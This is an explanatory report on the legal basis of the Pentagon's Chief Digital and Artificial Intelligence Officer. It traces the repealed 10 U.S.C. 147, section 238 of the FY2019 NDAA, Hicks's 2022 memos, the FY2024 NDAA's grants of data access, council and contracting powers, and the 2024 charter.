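# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer in law, and the mistaken citation to 10 U.S.C. 147

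## What section 147 said, and what it means to write an office into law

Section 147 of Title 10 of the United States Code (10 U.S.C. 147) provided for a Chief Diversity Officer. It never established the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The Code arranges permanent federal law by subject, and Title 10 covers the armed forces and the Defense Department. Congress added section 147 on January 1, 2021, through section 913 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2021. The NDAA is the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes, but does not provide, spending. Congress repealed section 147 on December 18, 2025, through section 901(b) of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, and the number is now vacant.

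The CDAO is the department's senior official for data, analytics and AI. The officer leads strategy and policy in those areas and provides digital infrastructure that the rest of the department uses to build and deploy its own AI tools. The office began with a memo signed in December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

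### The Chief Diversity Officer, 2021 to 2025

A pre-repeal printing of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has the full text of section 147. The section opens with "There is a Chief Diversity Officer of the Department of Defense." The Secretary of Defense appointed the officer, who reported directly to the Secretary. The appointee needed an extensive management or business background and experience with diversity and inclusion. Nobody could take the job within three years of leaving active duty as a commissioned officer in a regular component.

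The section then listed nine duties. The officer was to advise the department's leaders on diversity and inclusion, maintain a public strategic plan with metrics, and advise on training, outreach to recruits and universities' participation in defense research. The ninth duty covered anything else the Secretary might prescribe. None concerned artificial intelligence. The section took effect on February 1, 2021, a month after enactment.

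Congress removed all of this with one sentence. The current entry, as copied in the legal database Lexaris (*10 USC 147*), has only the section number, the word "Repealed", a citation to Public Law 119–60 and notes on what used to be there.

The repeal of section 147 came with a ban. In the bill text that the U.S. Congress (2025) printed on December 7, eleven days before enactment, section 901(f) forbids the Secretary to "maintain or employ a chief diversity officer or a substantially similar officer". Congress needed the ban because repealing section 147 removed only the requirement to have the officer. Without the ban, a Secretary who wanted a Chief Diversity Officer could still have appointed one by signing a memo. The ban is a separate provision that amends no part of Title 10.

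### Codified sections and statutory notes

Some provisions of a defense act amend Title 10 directly, by adding, rewriting or striking a numbered section. A section in Title 10 is called a *codified section*, and only another act of Congress can change it.

Other provisions stand alone, becoming law without changing any text in the Code. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the Code for the House of Representatives, usually prints such a provision before or beneath a section on a related subject, as a *statutory note*. Despite its name, the note is law rather than commentary, and its placement doesn't affect its legal force. Congress passed it in the same bill as the codified sections, it binds the Secretary of Defense just as fully, and changing it also takes an act of Congress.

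Section 913 of the FY2021 act produced both a codified section and a note. Its subsection (a) became section 147. Its subsection (b) amended nothing in Title 10, so the editors printed it as a note under section 147. The note created more posts than the section did. It required the Secretary of each military department and the Commandant of the Coast Guard to appoint a Senior Advisor for Diversity and Inclusion, with the same background requirement, a similar three-year bar, a direct reporting line and a list of duties. Repealing section 147 was not enough to eliminate those advisors too, so a separate subsection of section 901 of the FY2026 act, (e), repeals section 913. Lexaris records the two repeals separately.

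How tightly a provision binds depends on its verbs. The posts and offices below are all on the same two pages of the U.S. Code, except the Chief Information Officer, whose section is slightly earlier in the same chapter.

| Post or office | Form | Operative words | Who chooses the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer | Codified, section 142 | "There is a" | The President, with the Senate's consent |
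| Principal Advisor on Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction | Codified, section 145 | The Secretary "may designate" | The Secretary, from Senate-confirmed officials |
| Chief Diversity Officer (repealed) | Codified, section 147 | "There is a" | The Secretary |
| Joint Energetics Transition Office | Codified, section 148 | The Secretary "shall establish" | The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
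| Senior Advisors for Diversity and Inclusion (repealed) | Note under section 147 | Each Secretary "shall appoint" | The Secretary of each military department; the Commandant for the Coast Guard |

Whether the law requires an office depends on the wording of the provision, so having a section in Title 10 is a poor test. The Secretary can leave the post of advisor on weapons of mass destruction empty, even though it has its own section. By contrast, the service secretaries had to appoint diversity advisors while the note providing for them was in force.

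Codification still makes some practical difference. A numbered section appears in the chapter's table of contents, where anyone looking for the department's senior officials will find it. A note is easy to miss and awkward to cite. The main law on the department's AI activities, section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, is cited as "Public Law 115–232; 10 U.S.C. 4061 note prec.", where "prec." means that the note comes before section 4061 rather than under it. Congress also tends to use free-standing provisions for things it expects to be temporary. For instance, a note under the old section 146 protected the staff of one small Pentagon office from involuntary separation for one year.

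But notes can also make permanent changes. One renamed the department's small-business offices and provided that any reference to an old name in any law or regulation counts as a reference to the new one.

Congress can reuse section numbers. At least two other provisions were numbered 142 before the one on the Chief Information Officer. Congress could enact a new section 147 at any time, so a citation to that section needs a date.

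### Directives and memos

The remaining two forms come from inside the Pentagon. Section 113 of Title 10 gives the Secretary authority, direction and control over the department. Section 131 lists the officials who make up the Secretary's own office and lets the Secretary add others. A Secretary therefore doesn't need a new law to create an office, staff it and put somebody in charge.

A *departmental directive* is the more settled way of doing this. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it after the affected parts of the department have had a chance to comment, and it joins a numbered series of standing policy documents. A directive that charters an office typically sets out the office's responsibilities, its relationships with other offices and the powers the Secretary delegates to its head. The directive stays in force until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary reissues or cancels it.

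A *memo* is a signed instruction that can take effect the same day, so it is quicker than a directive. The signer, a successor or a superior can undo it with another memo. Pentagon leaders often use a memo to start a change and issue the directive later, and Congress doesn't vote on either one.

Neither form can override a statute. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the CDAO by memo and wanted the department's Chief Data Officer to work under it, but section 903(b)(3) of the FY2020 NDAA required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memo therefore made the data officer "operationally aligned" to the CDAO and left the formal reporting line in place. This in effect gave the data officer two bosses.

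### A fully codified post: the Chief Information Officer

Congress has written nearly everything about that Chief Information Officer (CIO) post into the Code. The copy in PolicyRisk's *§142 Chief Information Officer*, which does not yet include any changes from the FY2026 NDAA, begins with "There is a", as the old section 147 did, but goes much further. It requires the President to appoint the CIO from among civilians, with the Senate's consent. No Secretary could make a post subject to Senate consent by memo.

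The section gives the CIO authority, direction and control over the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's communications and computing, and over certain cybersecurity work at the National Security Agency. The CIO also sets policy on the electromagnetic spectrum, precision navigation and timing, and the architecture of the department's networks and cyber defenses.

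Two further powers give the CIO leverage over other organizations in the Pentagon. The first is over money. Military departments and defense agencies with responsibilities in the CIO's fields must send the CIO their proposed budgets for that work before those budgets go to the Pentagon's comptroller. The CIO reviews them and certifies whether each is adequate, in a report due to the Secretary by January 31 of the year before the fiscal year in question. By March 31 the Secretary must tell Congress which budgets were found inadequate and what the Secretary proposes to do about them, so a service that underfunds its networks risks having Congress learn of it.

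The CIO's other power is to set standards for information technology. No military department or defense agency may develop or buy technology that does not meet them, and the CIO must run a process for certifying compliance.

Section 142 also requires the CIO to "report directly to the Secretary of Defense" in performing these duties. If a Deputy Secretary put the CIO under one of the under secretaries, that would conflict with this requirement.

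Congress has still changed the CIO's job through NDAAs. In 2017 it added a requirement of Senate confirmation, effective at the start of 2019, and in 2019 it removed the CIO's responsibility for nuclear command and control systems. Although the CIO's post is the most thoroughly codified technology post in the Pentagon, some of its duties come from notes beneath section 142 rather than the section itself. One note, from the FY2021 act, requires the CIO to oversee schedules for replacing aging encryption across the department, and to use the section's budget and standard-setting powers when a service's plans create unacceptable risk to military operations.

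### Where the CDAO fits

The CDAO has no equivalent of section 142. Statutes do give the officer work and powers. Hicks cited section 238 of the FY2019 act as the legal basis for the office, and section 1521 of the FY2024 act puts the CDAO at the head of a governing council. Both are free-standing provisions that bind the department. But Title 10 seems to have no section that opens with "There is a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" and then sets out a method of appointment and a reporting line.

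The gap has already affected the CDAO's reporting line. In August 2025 a memo from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO from the Deputy Secretary's direct supervision to that of an under secretary, which required no act of Congress. A Congressional Research Service briefing contrasted this with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, which had also moved up and down the hierarchy. In section 913 of the FY2024 NDAA (unrelated to the section 913 that created the Chief Diversity Officer), Congress directed that unit's head to report to the Secretary "without intervening authority". The briefing noted that Congress could do the same for the CDAO.

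Recent drafting in Congress also suggests, though it does not prove, that no codified section on the CDAO exists. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina (2026) proposed rewriting section 238 to name the CDAO as leader of the department's AI activities. The amendment cited section 238 as a note before section 4061 and proposed no new section of Title 10. A drafter who had a codified CDAO section to work with would most likely have amended it, or at least cited it when defining the officer. The amendment's definition cites no such section and identifies the CDAO by title alone, adding "or such successor official as the Secretary of Defense may designate".

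The FY2027 NDAA could still change the office's legal status. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) described the vote as mostly party-line and shaped by Democratic opposition to the war in Iran. A vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that follows defense spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of that version lists a new Under Secretary for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would double as the CIO. The summary's pages on data and AI mention no section establishing a CDAO, though a summary can leave things out. Congress had not enacted a final bill by December 3. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders hoped to attach it to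 a year-end spending package.

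## From the Joint AI Center to the office created by memo, 2018 to 2022

The CDAO's office grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which also began with a memo. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed it on June 27, 2018, and put the center under Dana Deasy, then the CIO. The center's job was to give the whole department a common set of AI standards, tools, data and expertise.

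Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, told a House subcommittee that the JAIC would coordinate all AI projects above $15 million but would not control their execution or the services' funding for them. It would do this by getting the services to use common software tools, manage data well, test rigorously and follow shared technical standards. Deasy expected the JAIC to take a greater role later, "when properly resourced". Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the JAIC would oversee almost all of the department's AI work, with the services and defense agencies keeping authority over projects under $15 million, which suggests much more power over the larger projects than the center had in practice.

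The JAIC also had its own projects. In one of the first, its staff worked with the Army to predict maintenance problems on H-60 helicopters. Another adapted existing AI tools to help respond to hurricanes and wildfires.

### Section 238 as Congress first wrote it

Section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA became law on August 13, 2018, almost seven weeks after Shanahan's memo. The JAIC therefore came before the section, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as established pursuant to section 238. Deasy's statement that the founding of the JAIC "dovetailed" with the section is more accurate. The section's original text, in the US Code's *Research and development projects* (2018), does not mention the JAIC.

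The section required the Secretary to establish a set of activities to coordinate the development of AI and its transition into operational use. Within a year, the Secretary also had to designate a senior official "with principal responsibility" for coordinating the development and demonstration of AI and machine learning. Congress did not say who the official should be, what rank they should hold or whom they should report to.

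It was more specific about the work. The official had to:

- write a strategic plan, with a roadmap for developing and fielding AI
- speed up fielding by using whatever flexibility existed in the rules on hiring, buying and partnerships
- advise the military departments and check that their AI programs matched the department's priorities
- develop guidance on classifying AI work, and help write ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations
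- regularly convene officials from across the department to settle AI policy.

Two phrases weakened these duties. The official had to perform many of them only "to the degree practicable", and the Secretary had to provide access only to the services' information that "the Secretary considers appropriate". A service that didn't want to share its data could therefore ask the Secretary to withhold it, and nothing in section 238 would have prevented the Secretary from agreeing.

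### The 2021 amendment

Congress rewrote much of section 238 in the same act that created the Chief Diversity Officer. It gave the diversity post a numbered section of Title 10, but for AI it amended the existing free-standing provision. The amendment is section 232 of the act, in the US Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). It cites section 238 as a note under section 2358 of Title 10, where the Code's editors printed it at the time. They have since moved the note ahead of section 4061.

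Section 232 required the JAIC's director to report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority", which removed the center from the CIO's authority. Congress required this change eleven months before Hicks's memo of December 2021, though the Congressional Research Service attributes the change to the memo.

The requirement ran for two years, until the start of January 2023. It would continue after that only if the Deputy Secretary decided that it should and notified the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before the two years ended.

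The amendment also strengthened the rest of the section. Congress removed "to the degree practicable", which made the duties unconditional. It expanded the list of activities to include buying AI and delivering it directly to the armed forces. The designated official had to develop standard data formats and make agreements with each service on the use of data and models. The Secretary had 180 days to issue regulations on access to information, and these had to let the JAIC's director "discover, access, share, and appropriately reuse" the services' data and models.

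The most important change for the future CDAO was that section 238 now defined "Joint Artificial Intelligence Center" as the center that the 2018 memo had established "or any successor to such Center". If the Pentagon renamed the JAIC or merged it into something larger, the new body would inherit its data access and, for as long as that arrangement lasted, its direct reporting line to the Deputy Secretary. Section 233 of the same act used the same definition when it required the JAIC to have a board of outside advisors that met at least once a quarter.

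However, a successor to the JAIC would not necessarily inherit everything in section 238. The reporting line and guaranteed data access belonged to the JAIC's director, while the long list of duties belonged to the designated senior official. Congress did not require one person to hold both roles, so the head of a successor body would have the duties only if the Secretary designated that person as the senior official.

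### Hicks's three memos

On December 8, 2021, Hicks signed the memo establishing the CDAO, effective February 1, 2022. On February 1 she signed two more memos, one on the office's functions and powers and the other on how it would share work with the rest of the Pentagon. The first, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), has the December memo attached.

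Explaining the change, a senior official told reporters that the department had set up its data and AI offices to operate "as if the others don't exist", so they weren't integrating their work and nobody was dealing with the overlaps and gaps (Federal News Network, *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services*, 2021).

Hicks brought four bodies together, on different terms:

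- **The JAIC.** The CDAO's office replaced it entirely.
- **The Defense Digital Service.** This team of software specialists had reported directly to the Secretary, and its leaders believed that this was a large part of why they could work fast. Hicks put the CDAO between them and the Secretary.
- **The Chief Data Officer.** The officer's staff moved to the CDAO's office, but the officer still reported through the CIO.
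- **Advana.** This data platform, which the Pentagon's comptroller uses in preparing the department's accounts for audit, moved over from the comptroller's office. Hicks added it in February; the December memo doesn't mention it.

The December memo cites section 238 once, in the sentence where Hicks made the CDAO's office the JAIC's successor, reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary "pursuant to Section 238". The citation therefore covers only the succession and the reporting line. For the Defense Digital Service, Hicks relied on the departmental directive that governed it. So the 2022 office had a partial basis in statute, through the JAIC, and otherwise depended on the Secretary's general power to organize the department.

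The first February memo made the CDAO a Principal Staff Assistant, a senior official who advises the Secretary on a field and oversees policy in it. The CDAO was to lead on strategy and policy, provide infrastructure, remove obstacles to the use of data and AI, expand the use of tools that had worked in one part of the department, and send digital specialists to help in a crisis.

Hicks then listed the CDAO's powers. The CDAO took over the existing authorities of the merged bodies, including the JAIC's authority to buy things and the use of special hiring rules. The CDAO could ask other offices to waive departmental rules that got in the way of digital projects, and those offices had to answer within set deadlines. The broadest power was a delegation that let the CDAO exercise all of the Secretary's authority within the assigned field, except where a statute or executive order specifically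 limited it.

Hicks meant these memos to be temporary. She asked for a draft of a permanent charter by June 1, 2022, but the department didn't issue one until November 2024. The charter, a Department of Defense directive titled *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), was approved by Hicks and canceled all three of her memos and Shanahan's from 2018.

### Dividing the work with the CIO and others

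The second memo of February 1, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), left the CIO in charge of what Hicks called core infrastructure: cybersecurity, cloud computing, data transmission and networks. The CDAO would help decide what that infrastructure needed to do and set policy for the data, analytics and AI running on it. The official who briefed reporters in December had described this split as standard in industry.

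The CIO still had stronger powers, including authority under 10 U.S.C. 142 to review budgets and set technology standards. Neither February memo gave the CDAO a comparable power over AI budgets. A CDAO who thought a service was spending too little on AI could advise, write policy or appeal to the Deputy Secretary, but could not trigger a report to Congress as the CIO could.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to whom the CDAO has reported since the 2025 change, led AI policy from basic research through the earlier stages of prototyping. The CDAO took over when a prototype was ready to try in operations. The CDAO also led policy on the responsible use of AI, in collaboration with the under secretary and the department's office for operational testing. The comptroller kept responsibility for the department's audit, but the CDAO now had to make sure that Advana itself could pass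 one.

### The Chief Data Officer as a test case

Hicks had limited power to change the Chief Data Officer's job by memo, because Congress had already settled much of it. Michael Conlin became the department's first data officer in 2018, under the Chief Management Officer, a senior official responsible for business operations. A government-wide law then required every agency to have a data officer, so the department could not abolish the post.

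Congress moved the chief data officer post into the CIO's office in section 903 of the FY2020 NDAA. The section, as quoted in Federal News Network's *Pentagon racing to establish new chief data officer within CIO's office*, gives the data officer access to "all Department of Defense data", including data from warfighting missions. Deasy planned a data office of about ten people.

A year later Congress abolished the post of Chief Management Officer, and the Pentagon had to reassign its work. In the Department of Defense memo *Disestablishment of the Chief Management Officer of the DoD* (2021), the Deputy Secretary at the time consolidated the data officer's organization with the CIO, citing section 903(b)(2). The memo also moved Advana to the comptroller.

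Thirteen months later, Hicks wanted to transfer both Advana and the data officer. She could transfer Advana from the comptroller by memo, "to the extent permitted by current law". But section 903(b)(3) prevented her from transferring the data officer, so she moved only the officer's staff.

The memos do not define "operationally aligned", the phrase Hicks used for the officer's relationship with the CDAO. It presumably meant that the CDAO would set the officer's priorities. If the CDAO and the CIO had disagreed about those priorities, the law would have supported the CIO, even though the CDAO had the staff. No such disagreement could arise at first, because Hicks made John Sherman, then the CIO, the acting CDAO as well.

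The arrangement also complicated the CDAO's claim to data. Hicks listed the right to "access all DoD data" under section 903 among the powers the CDAO was taking over, but Congress had given that right to the data officer, who was not legally the CDAO's subordinate. The amended section 238 was a firmer basis for the claim because it guaranteed data access to the JAIC's director and therefore to the head of any successor office.

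In her first February memo, Hicks told the CDAO to draft a legislative proposal that would let the data officer report directly to the CDAO, so she evidently accepted that she could not order the change herself. The 2024 directive went further and made the CDAO the department's Chief Data Officer, citing the government-wide law on agency data officers.

### What a later Deputy Secretary could take back

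A later Deputy Secretary could have abolished the title of CDAO by memo, since neither section 238 nor section 903 used it. The department would still have needed a senior official for AI and a data officer reporting through the CIO. If the office stayed in place, its individual powers differed in how easily a Deputy Secretary could remove them:

| What the office could do in 2022 | Source of the power | Could a later Deputy Secretary withdraw it by memo? |
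|---|---|---|
| Lead policy on data and analytics | Hicks's memos | Yes |
| Perform the AI duties in section 238 | Section 238 and the choice of senior official | Only by giving them to another senior official |
| Get data and models from the services | Section 238, as amended in 2021 | No, while the office remained the JAIC's successor |
| Report directly to the Deputy Secretary | Section 238 and Hicks's memos | Not before January 2023; afterwards yes, unless a Deputy Secretary had extended the requirement |
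| Run the Defense Digital Service and Advana | Hicks's memos | Yes |
| Direct the Chief Data Officer's staff | Hicks's memos | Yes |
| Buy things under the JAIC's acquisition authority | Section 808 of the FY2021 NDAA and an under secretary's memo | Not entirely, because of section 808 |
| Request waivers of departmental rules | Hicks's memos and an earlier directive | Yes |

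## What the FY2024 defense act gave the officer

The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 became law on December 22, 2023. It gave powers and duties to the CDAO by title but did not create the post, which still rested on Hicks's memos.

Congress had begun to give the office's powers a firmer legal basis a year earlier. Several of the powers that the office took over in 2022 legally belonged to the JAIC's director, a post that no longer existed. Section 212 of the FY2023 NDAA, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022), transferred them to the senior AI official whom the Secretary designates under section 238. A final clause replaced references to the JAIC in all other federal laws and documents with references to that official. The section thus gave one official both the duties and the data access that section 238 had split between two.

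Section 212 also deleted section 903(b)(3), which had kept the Chief Data Officer under the CIO. This allowed the 2024 directive to give the CDAO the role of Chief Data Officer.

The powers in section 212 go to whomever the Secretary designates, so a Secretary could move them by designating someone else. Most of the FY2024 provisions name the CDAO, so the Secretary cannot reassign them that way.

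### Access to data

Under section 1521(a) of the FY2024 act, the CDAO "may access and control, on behalf of the Secretary of Defense, any data" that a component of the department collects, acquires, accesses or uses. The law firm Perkins Coie called this "an extraordinarily broad grant of authority". Govinfo's *Chapter 301—Research and Engineering Generally*, the official text of that part of the Code, prints the provision as a note under section 4001 of Title 10.

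The definition of "component" comes from section 1513 of the FY2023 NDAA and covers military departments, combatant commands and Defense Agencies. These hold most of the department's data, but the definition excludes the Joint Staff and the Secretary's own staff, including the under secretaries. To get their data, the CDAO would need another legal basis, such as the Chief Data Officer's right of access under section 903.

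Section 1521(a) also requires the CDAO to act "consistent with" section 1513, which requires the Deputy Secretary to hold the heads of components accountable for making their data available, under plans that both the component's head and the Deputy Secretary have approved. It isn't clear how far this limits the CDAO. If access depends on an approved plan, the head of a service could block the CDAO by refusing to approve one. If the CDAO only has to respect existing plans, the CDAO could take data wherever there is no plan. The second reading seems more likely, because under the first, section 1521(a) would add little to section 1513.

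Section 1544 of the FY2024 act required the Secretary of Defense to issue guidance by April 20, 2024 on how the CDAO should "access, control, and maintain" components' data.

The power has other soft spots:

- The CDAO acts on the Secretary's behalf, so the Secretary can side with a service in a dispute.
- Section 1521(a) doesn't define "control", which could mean anything from setting data formats to deciding who may see a dataset.
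- It has no penalty for a component that refuses, and no procedure for settling disagreements.

The word "may" also lets the CDAO choose not to use the power. An earlier bill by Senators Joe Manchin and Mike Rounds, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023), was more explicit. Under it, the CDAO would "maintain the authority, but not the requirement" to access and control data. The word "maintain" suggests that the two senators thought the CDAO already had this authority and wanted to confirm it.

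Section 1523 is much narrower than section 1521(a), but it imposes duties. The full text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023). The section concerns data on "foreign key terrain and relational frameworks in cyberspace", which presumably means the foreign networks that matter most in a conflict and how they connect. The Secretary, acting through the CDAO, must provide the infrastructure and contracts needed to manage and analyze this data in order to plan cyber operations, give warning of military activity and judge how to respond to rivals.

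The CDAO must list the relevant data held across the department, including by its intelligence agencies. The CDAO must then plan improvements, make the data accessible and see that analysts apply AI to it. Because the data can include information about Americans, the CDAO must also work with the department's privacy and civil liberties official. Section 1523 does not authorize any new collection or use of data. The CDAO had to brief the defense and intelligence committees by April 20, 2024, and at least twice a year after that.

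### The Governing Council

Section 1521(b) rewrote paragraph (d)(3) of section 238. The old paragraph required the designated AI official to convene officials regularly to settle AI policy. The new one requires the Secretary to establish a CDAO Governing Council to oversee policy on the "responsible, coordinated, and ethical" use of data and AI.

The department already had a council of this kind. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*, it had replaced a steering group led by the JAIC and raised the meetings from three-star to four-star level. In Breaking Defense's *CDAO governing council aims for transparency, voice for key stakeholders* (2022), Margaret Palmieri, then the deputy CDAO, described it as the place to "duke it out" before taking a proposal to the Deputy Secretary. Before the act, department leaders could have dissolved the council or changed its members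 without going to Congress, as they must now.

The CDAO heads the Council. Its other members are:

- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment, research and engineering, intelligence and security, and policy
- the CIO
- the Joint Staff's director for communications and computing, known as the J-6
- the director of the office that assesses the cost of defense programs
- the Director of Administration and Management
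- the senior acquisition officials of the military departments.

The act lists an Under Secretary for "Research and Evaluation", a post that does not exist. The Manchin–Rounds bill had the correct title, so the wrong title in the act is almost certainly a copying error.

The CDAO chairs a council that includes four under secretaries, who, unlike the CDAO, require Senate confirmation. Since the reporting line changed in 2025, the CDAO has reported to one of those under secretaries. The act has no voting rules and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the CDAO and the other members. It gives the Council, led by the CDAO, oversight of policy across the department. Perkins Coie instead described the Council as overseeing the CDAO.

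The Council's main duties are to simplify how the department organizes its AI work, coordinate with the defense industry, and issue guidance on ethics, bias and access to data and models. It also recommends how the armed forces should use AI in operations, runs an education program on data and AI, and keeps a scorecard on compliance with the department's data-sharing rules, called "data decrees". It can take on any other duty it considers appropriate. Congress added to the list a year later, according to GovCIO Media's *Congress Prioritizes AI, Modernization in Defense Funding Bill*.

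Much of this amounts to guidance and recommendations. The Council has no express power to approve or cancel a service's AI program.

It must meet at least twice each fiscal year and report on its activities to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees. The first report was due by June 19, 2024, 180 days after enactment, and another is due at least every 18 months after that. If the first arrived on the deadline, the second was due by December 19, 2025, and the third is due by June 19, 2027.

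There seems to be no public record of the Council meeting or reporting since the act. That is weak evidence that it hasn't done either, because the act doesn't require the department to publish the reports or announce the meetings.

### Checking AI systems

The act's strongest language on AI itself is in section 1544(b), which does not concern the Council. It requires the Secretary, acting through the CDAO, to create a process for checking whether the department's AI systems comply with a testing framework. The CDAO chooses the framework, which must put the department's responsible AI principles into practice.

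The process must provide for reporting and fixing any system that fails. If the fixes don't work, the department has to stop using the system until they do. This is the closest the act comes to giving the CDAO a veto over another organization's AI, but section 1544(b) doesn't specify who makes the final decision to stop, and the duty formally belongs to the Secretary. The process was due by April 20, 2024, and a briefing to Congress was due a month later.

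Two other provisions gave the CDAO specific projects. Section 1542 required the CDAO to develop a "bug bounty" program, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws, for the large AI models that the department was adopting. The CDAO had 180 days to develop it, if Congress provided the money, but could choose whether to carry it out. Section 346 required the CDAO to work with the Air Force and the under secretary for acquisition to design a trial of AI for planning aerial refueling.

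### Buying AI

The CDAO's power to sign contracts dates from section 808 of the FY2021 NDAA. ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* shows that Congress required the Secretary of Defense to delegate to the JAIC's director the authority to "exercise the functions of a head of an agency" in the center's acquisitions. In procurement law, the head of an agency is an official such as the Secretary of Defense or a service secretary. This authority let the JAIC run its own contracting instead of depending on another organization's contracting office.

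According to Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, the provision came from the House, and the Senate, whose version had no such provision, accepted it after changes to the details. Under the final version, the director could commit no more than $75 million to new contracts in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, and could sign none from October 1, 2025. The JAIC also had to have an acquisition executive who supervised its buying and answered to the under secretary for acquisition on those matters. The Secretary had to supply at least ten full-time staff from the department's existing workforce.

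Hicks claimed the authority for the CDAO by memo in February 2022, and section 212 of the FY2023 act then amended section 808 to replace the JAIC's director with the designated AI official. The office was slow to use the authority directly. According to a CDAO briefing on acquisition, the office's own procurement team became operational on November 30, 2023, almost three years after Congress passed section 808.

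By then the authority had less than two years left. Section 1541 of the FY2024 act extended it through fiscal year 2029 and barred new contracts under it from October 1, 2029 (ETO AGORA, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2023). The section left the $75 million cap unchanged.

AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions* correctly reports that the act extended the authority through 2029, but it gives the wrong section number (827) and the wrong new cap ($125 million). Section 827 exempts software contracts from earned value management, a method for tracking a project's cost and progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024). The wiki probably relied on a draft of the bill. It also places the bug bounty program in section 6097, but the program was enacted as section 1542.

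The cap applies to money that the official obligates or spends "to enter into new contracts" under section 808. Obligating money legally commits the government to paying it, so a contract's maximum value can far exceed $75 million if the office obligates only part of it in the first year. Later payments on the same contract probably don't count toward the cap, because the contract is no longer new.

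The office can also buy more than the cap allows by having another agency's contracting office make the award under that agency's own authority, since section 808 and its cap don't apply to such awards. Congress evidently expected this. Section 1541 required the CDAO to demonstrate by March 21, 2024 what the office had delivered under section 808, and to describe how it could use "the acquisition authorities of other Federal entities", with a list of the needs and funding involved.

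Although section 1541 names the CDAO for the demonstration, section 808 gives the authority to the designated AI official, so that authority would move if a different official were designated.

### Reviewing budgets

One of the Council's duties is to review funding for AI programs. This is much weaker than the CIO's power to certify budgets.

The CIO judges whether a service has proposed enough money, while the Council checks only whether AI spending follows the department's AI policies, so a service could spend almost nothing on AI and still pass. The Council reviews funding only "to the extent the head of the Council considers necessary", and it has no deadline. The act doesn't require a service to submit anything, and a bad review doesn't trigger a report to Congress. The comptroller, who assembles the department's budget, isn't a member of the Council.

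Congress has also used a middle option for other technology officials, who must review budgets but can't certify them. Section 217 of the FY2021 NDAA covers the officials who coordinate research in fields that the under secretary for research considers critical. They review every relevant research budget and advise the under secretary on risks, duplication and whether the spending fits the department's plans.

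None of the provisions described here gives the CDAO a power like the CIO's. Because section 142 covers information technology, the CIO may have more formal authority than the CDAO over budgets for the computing and networks that AI depends on.

### The officer's powers in 2022 and after the act

| Power | In 2022, under Hicks's memos | After the FY2024 act | Legal source after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
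| The post itself | Created by memo | Named in statute, but still created by memo | Hicks's memos |
| Get components' data | Data access as the JAIC's successor, under section 238 | May access and control any component's data | Section 1521(a), with section 1513 of the FY2023 act |
| Manage data on foreign networks | No specific duty | Must list it, improve it and make it accessible | Section 1523 |
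| Supervise the Chief Data Officer | Blocked by section 903(b)(3) | Allowed if the department chooses | Section 212 of the FY2023 act, which removed the block |
| Lead a council on AI policy | Yes, but leaders could dissolve the council | Yes, with members and minimum meetings set by law | Section 238(d)(3), as rewritten by section 1521(b) |
| Check AI systems | Led policy on responsible AI | Chooses the testing framework and runs a process that can end a system's use | Section 1544(b) |
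| Sign contracts | Up to $75 million a year in new contracts, through FY2025 | Same cap, through FY2029 | Section 808 of the FY2021 act, as amended by section 212 of the FY2023 act and section 1541 |
| Review AI budgets | No formal power | Through the Council, for compliance with policy only | Section 238(d)(3) |
| Certify budgets as adequate | No | No | None; the CIO has this power under 10 U.S.C. 142 |

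## How the office changed while the statutes stayed, 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 charter

*DOD Directive 5105.89 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) took effect on November 18, 2024, and gave the office its first permanent charter. The charter was still unfinished in June 2024, two years after the date Hicks had set for a draft. The DoD Inspector General found that the rest of the department had no clear definition of the CDAO's role, partly because of this delay.

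The FY2024 act was by then eleven months old, but the charter's operative text makes little use of it. The charter relies on section 113 of Title 10, the Secretary's general power over the department. It cites section 3520 of Title 44 for the role of Chief Data Officer and section 808 of the FY2021 act for the acquisition authority. It makes the CDAO the "Senior Official with Principal Responsibility for AI and Machine Learning", which is close to the wording of section 238, but cites neither section 238 nor section 1521. It also wrongly places section 1599f, on special hiring for cyber jobs, in Title 5 instead of Title 10.

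The charter has the CDAO identify, access, share and "appropriately reuse" data held by other parts of the department, which follows the language of the 2021 amendment to section 238. Section 1521(a) goes further and lets the CDAO "access and control" data. The charter is a directive, so it can't take away a power Congress has given, but a service that consulted only the charter would think the CDAO had a weaker claim to the service's data than the law provides.

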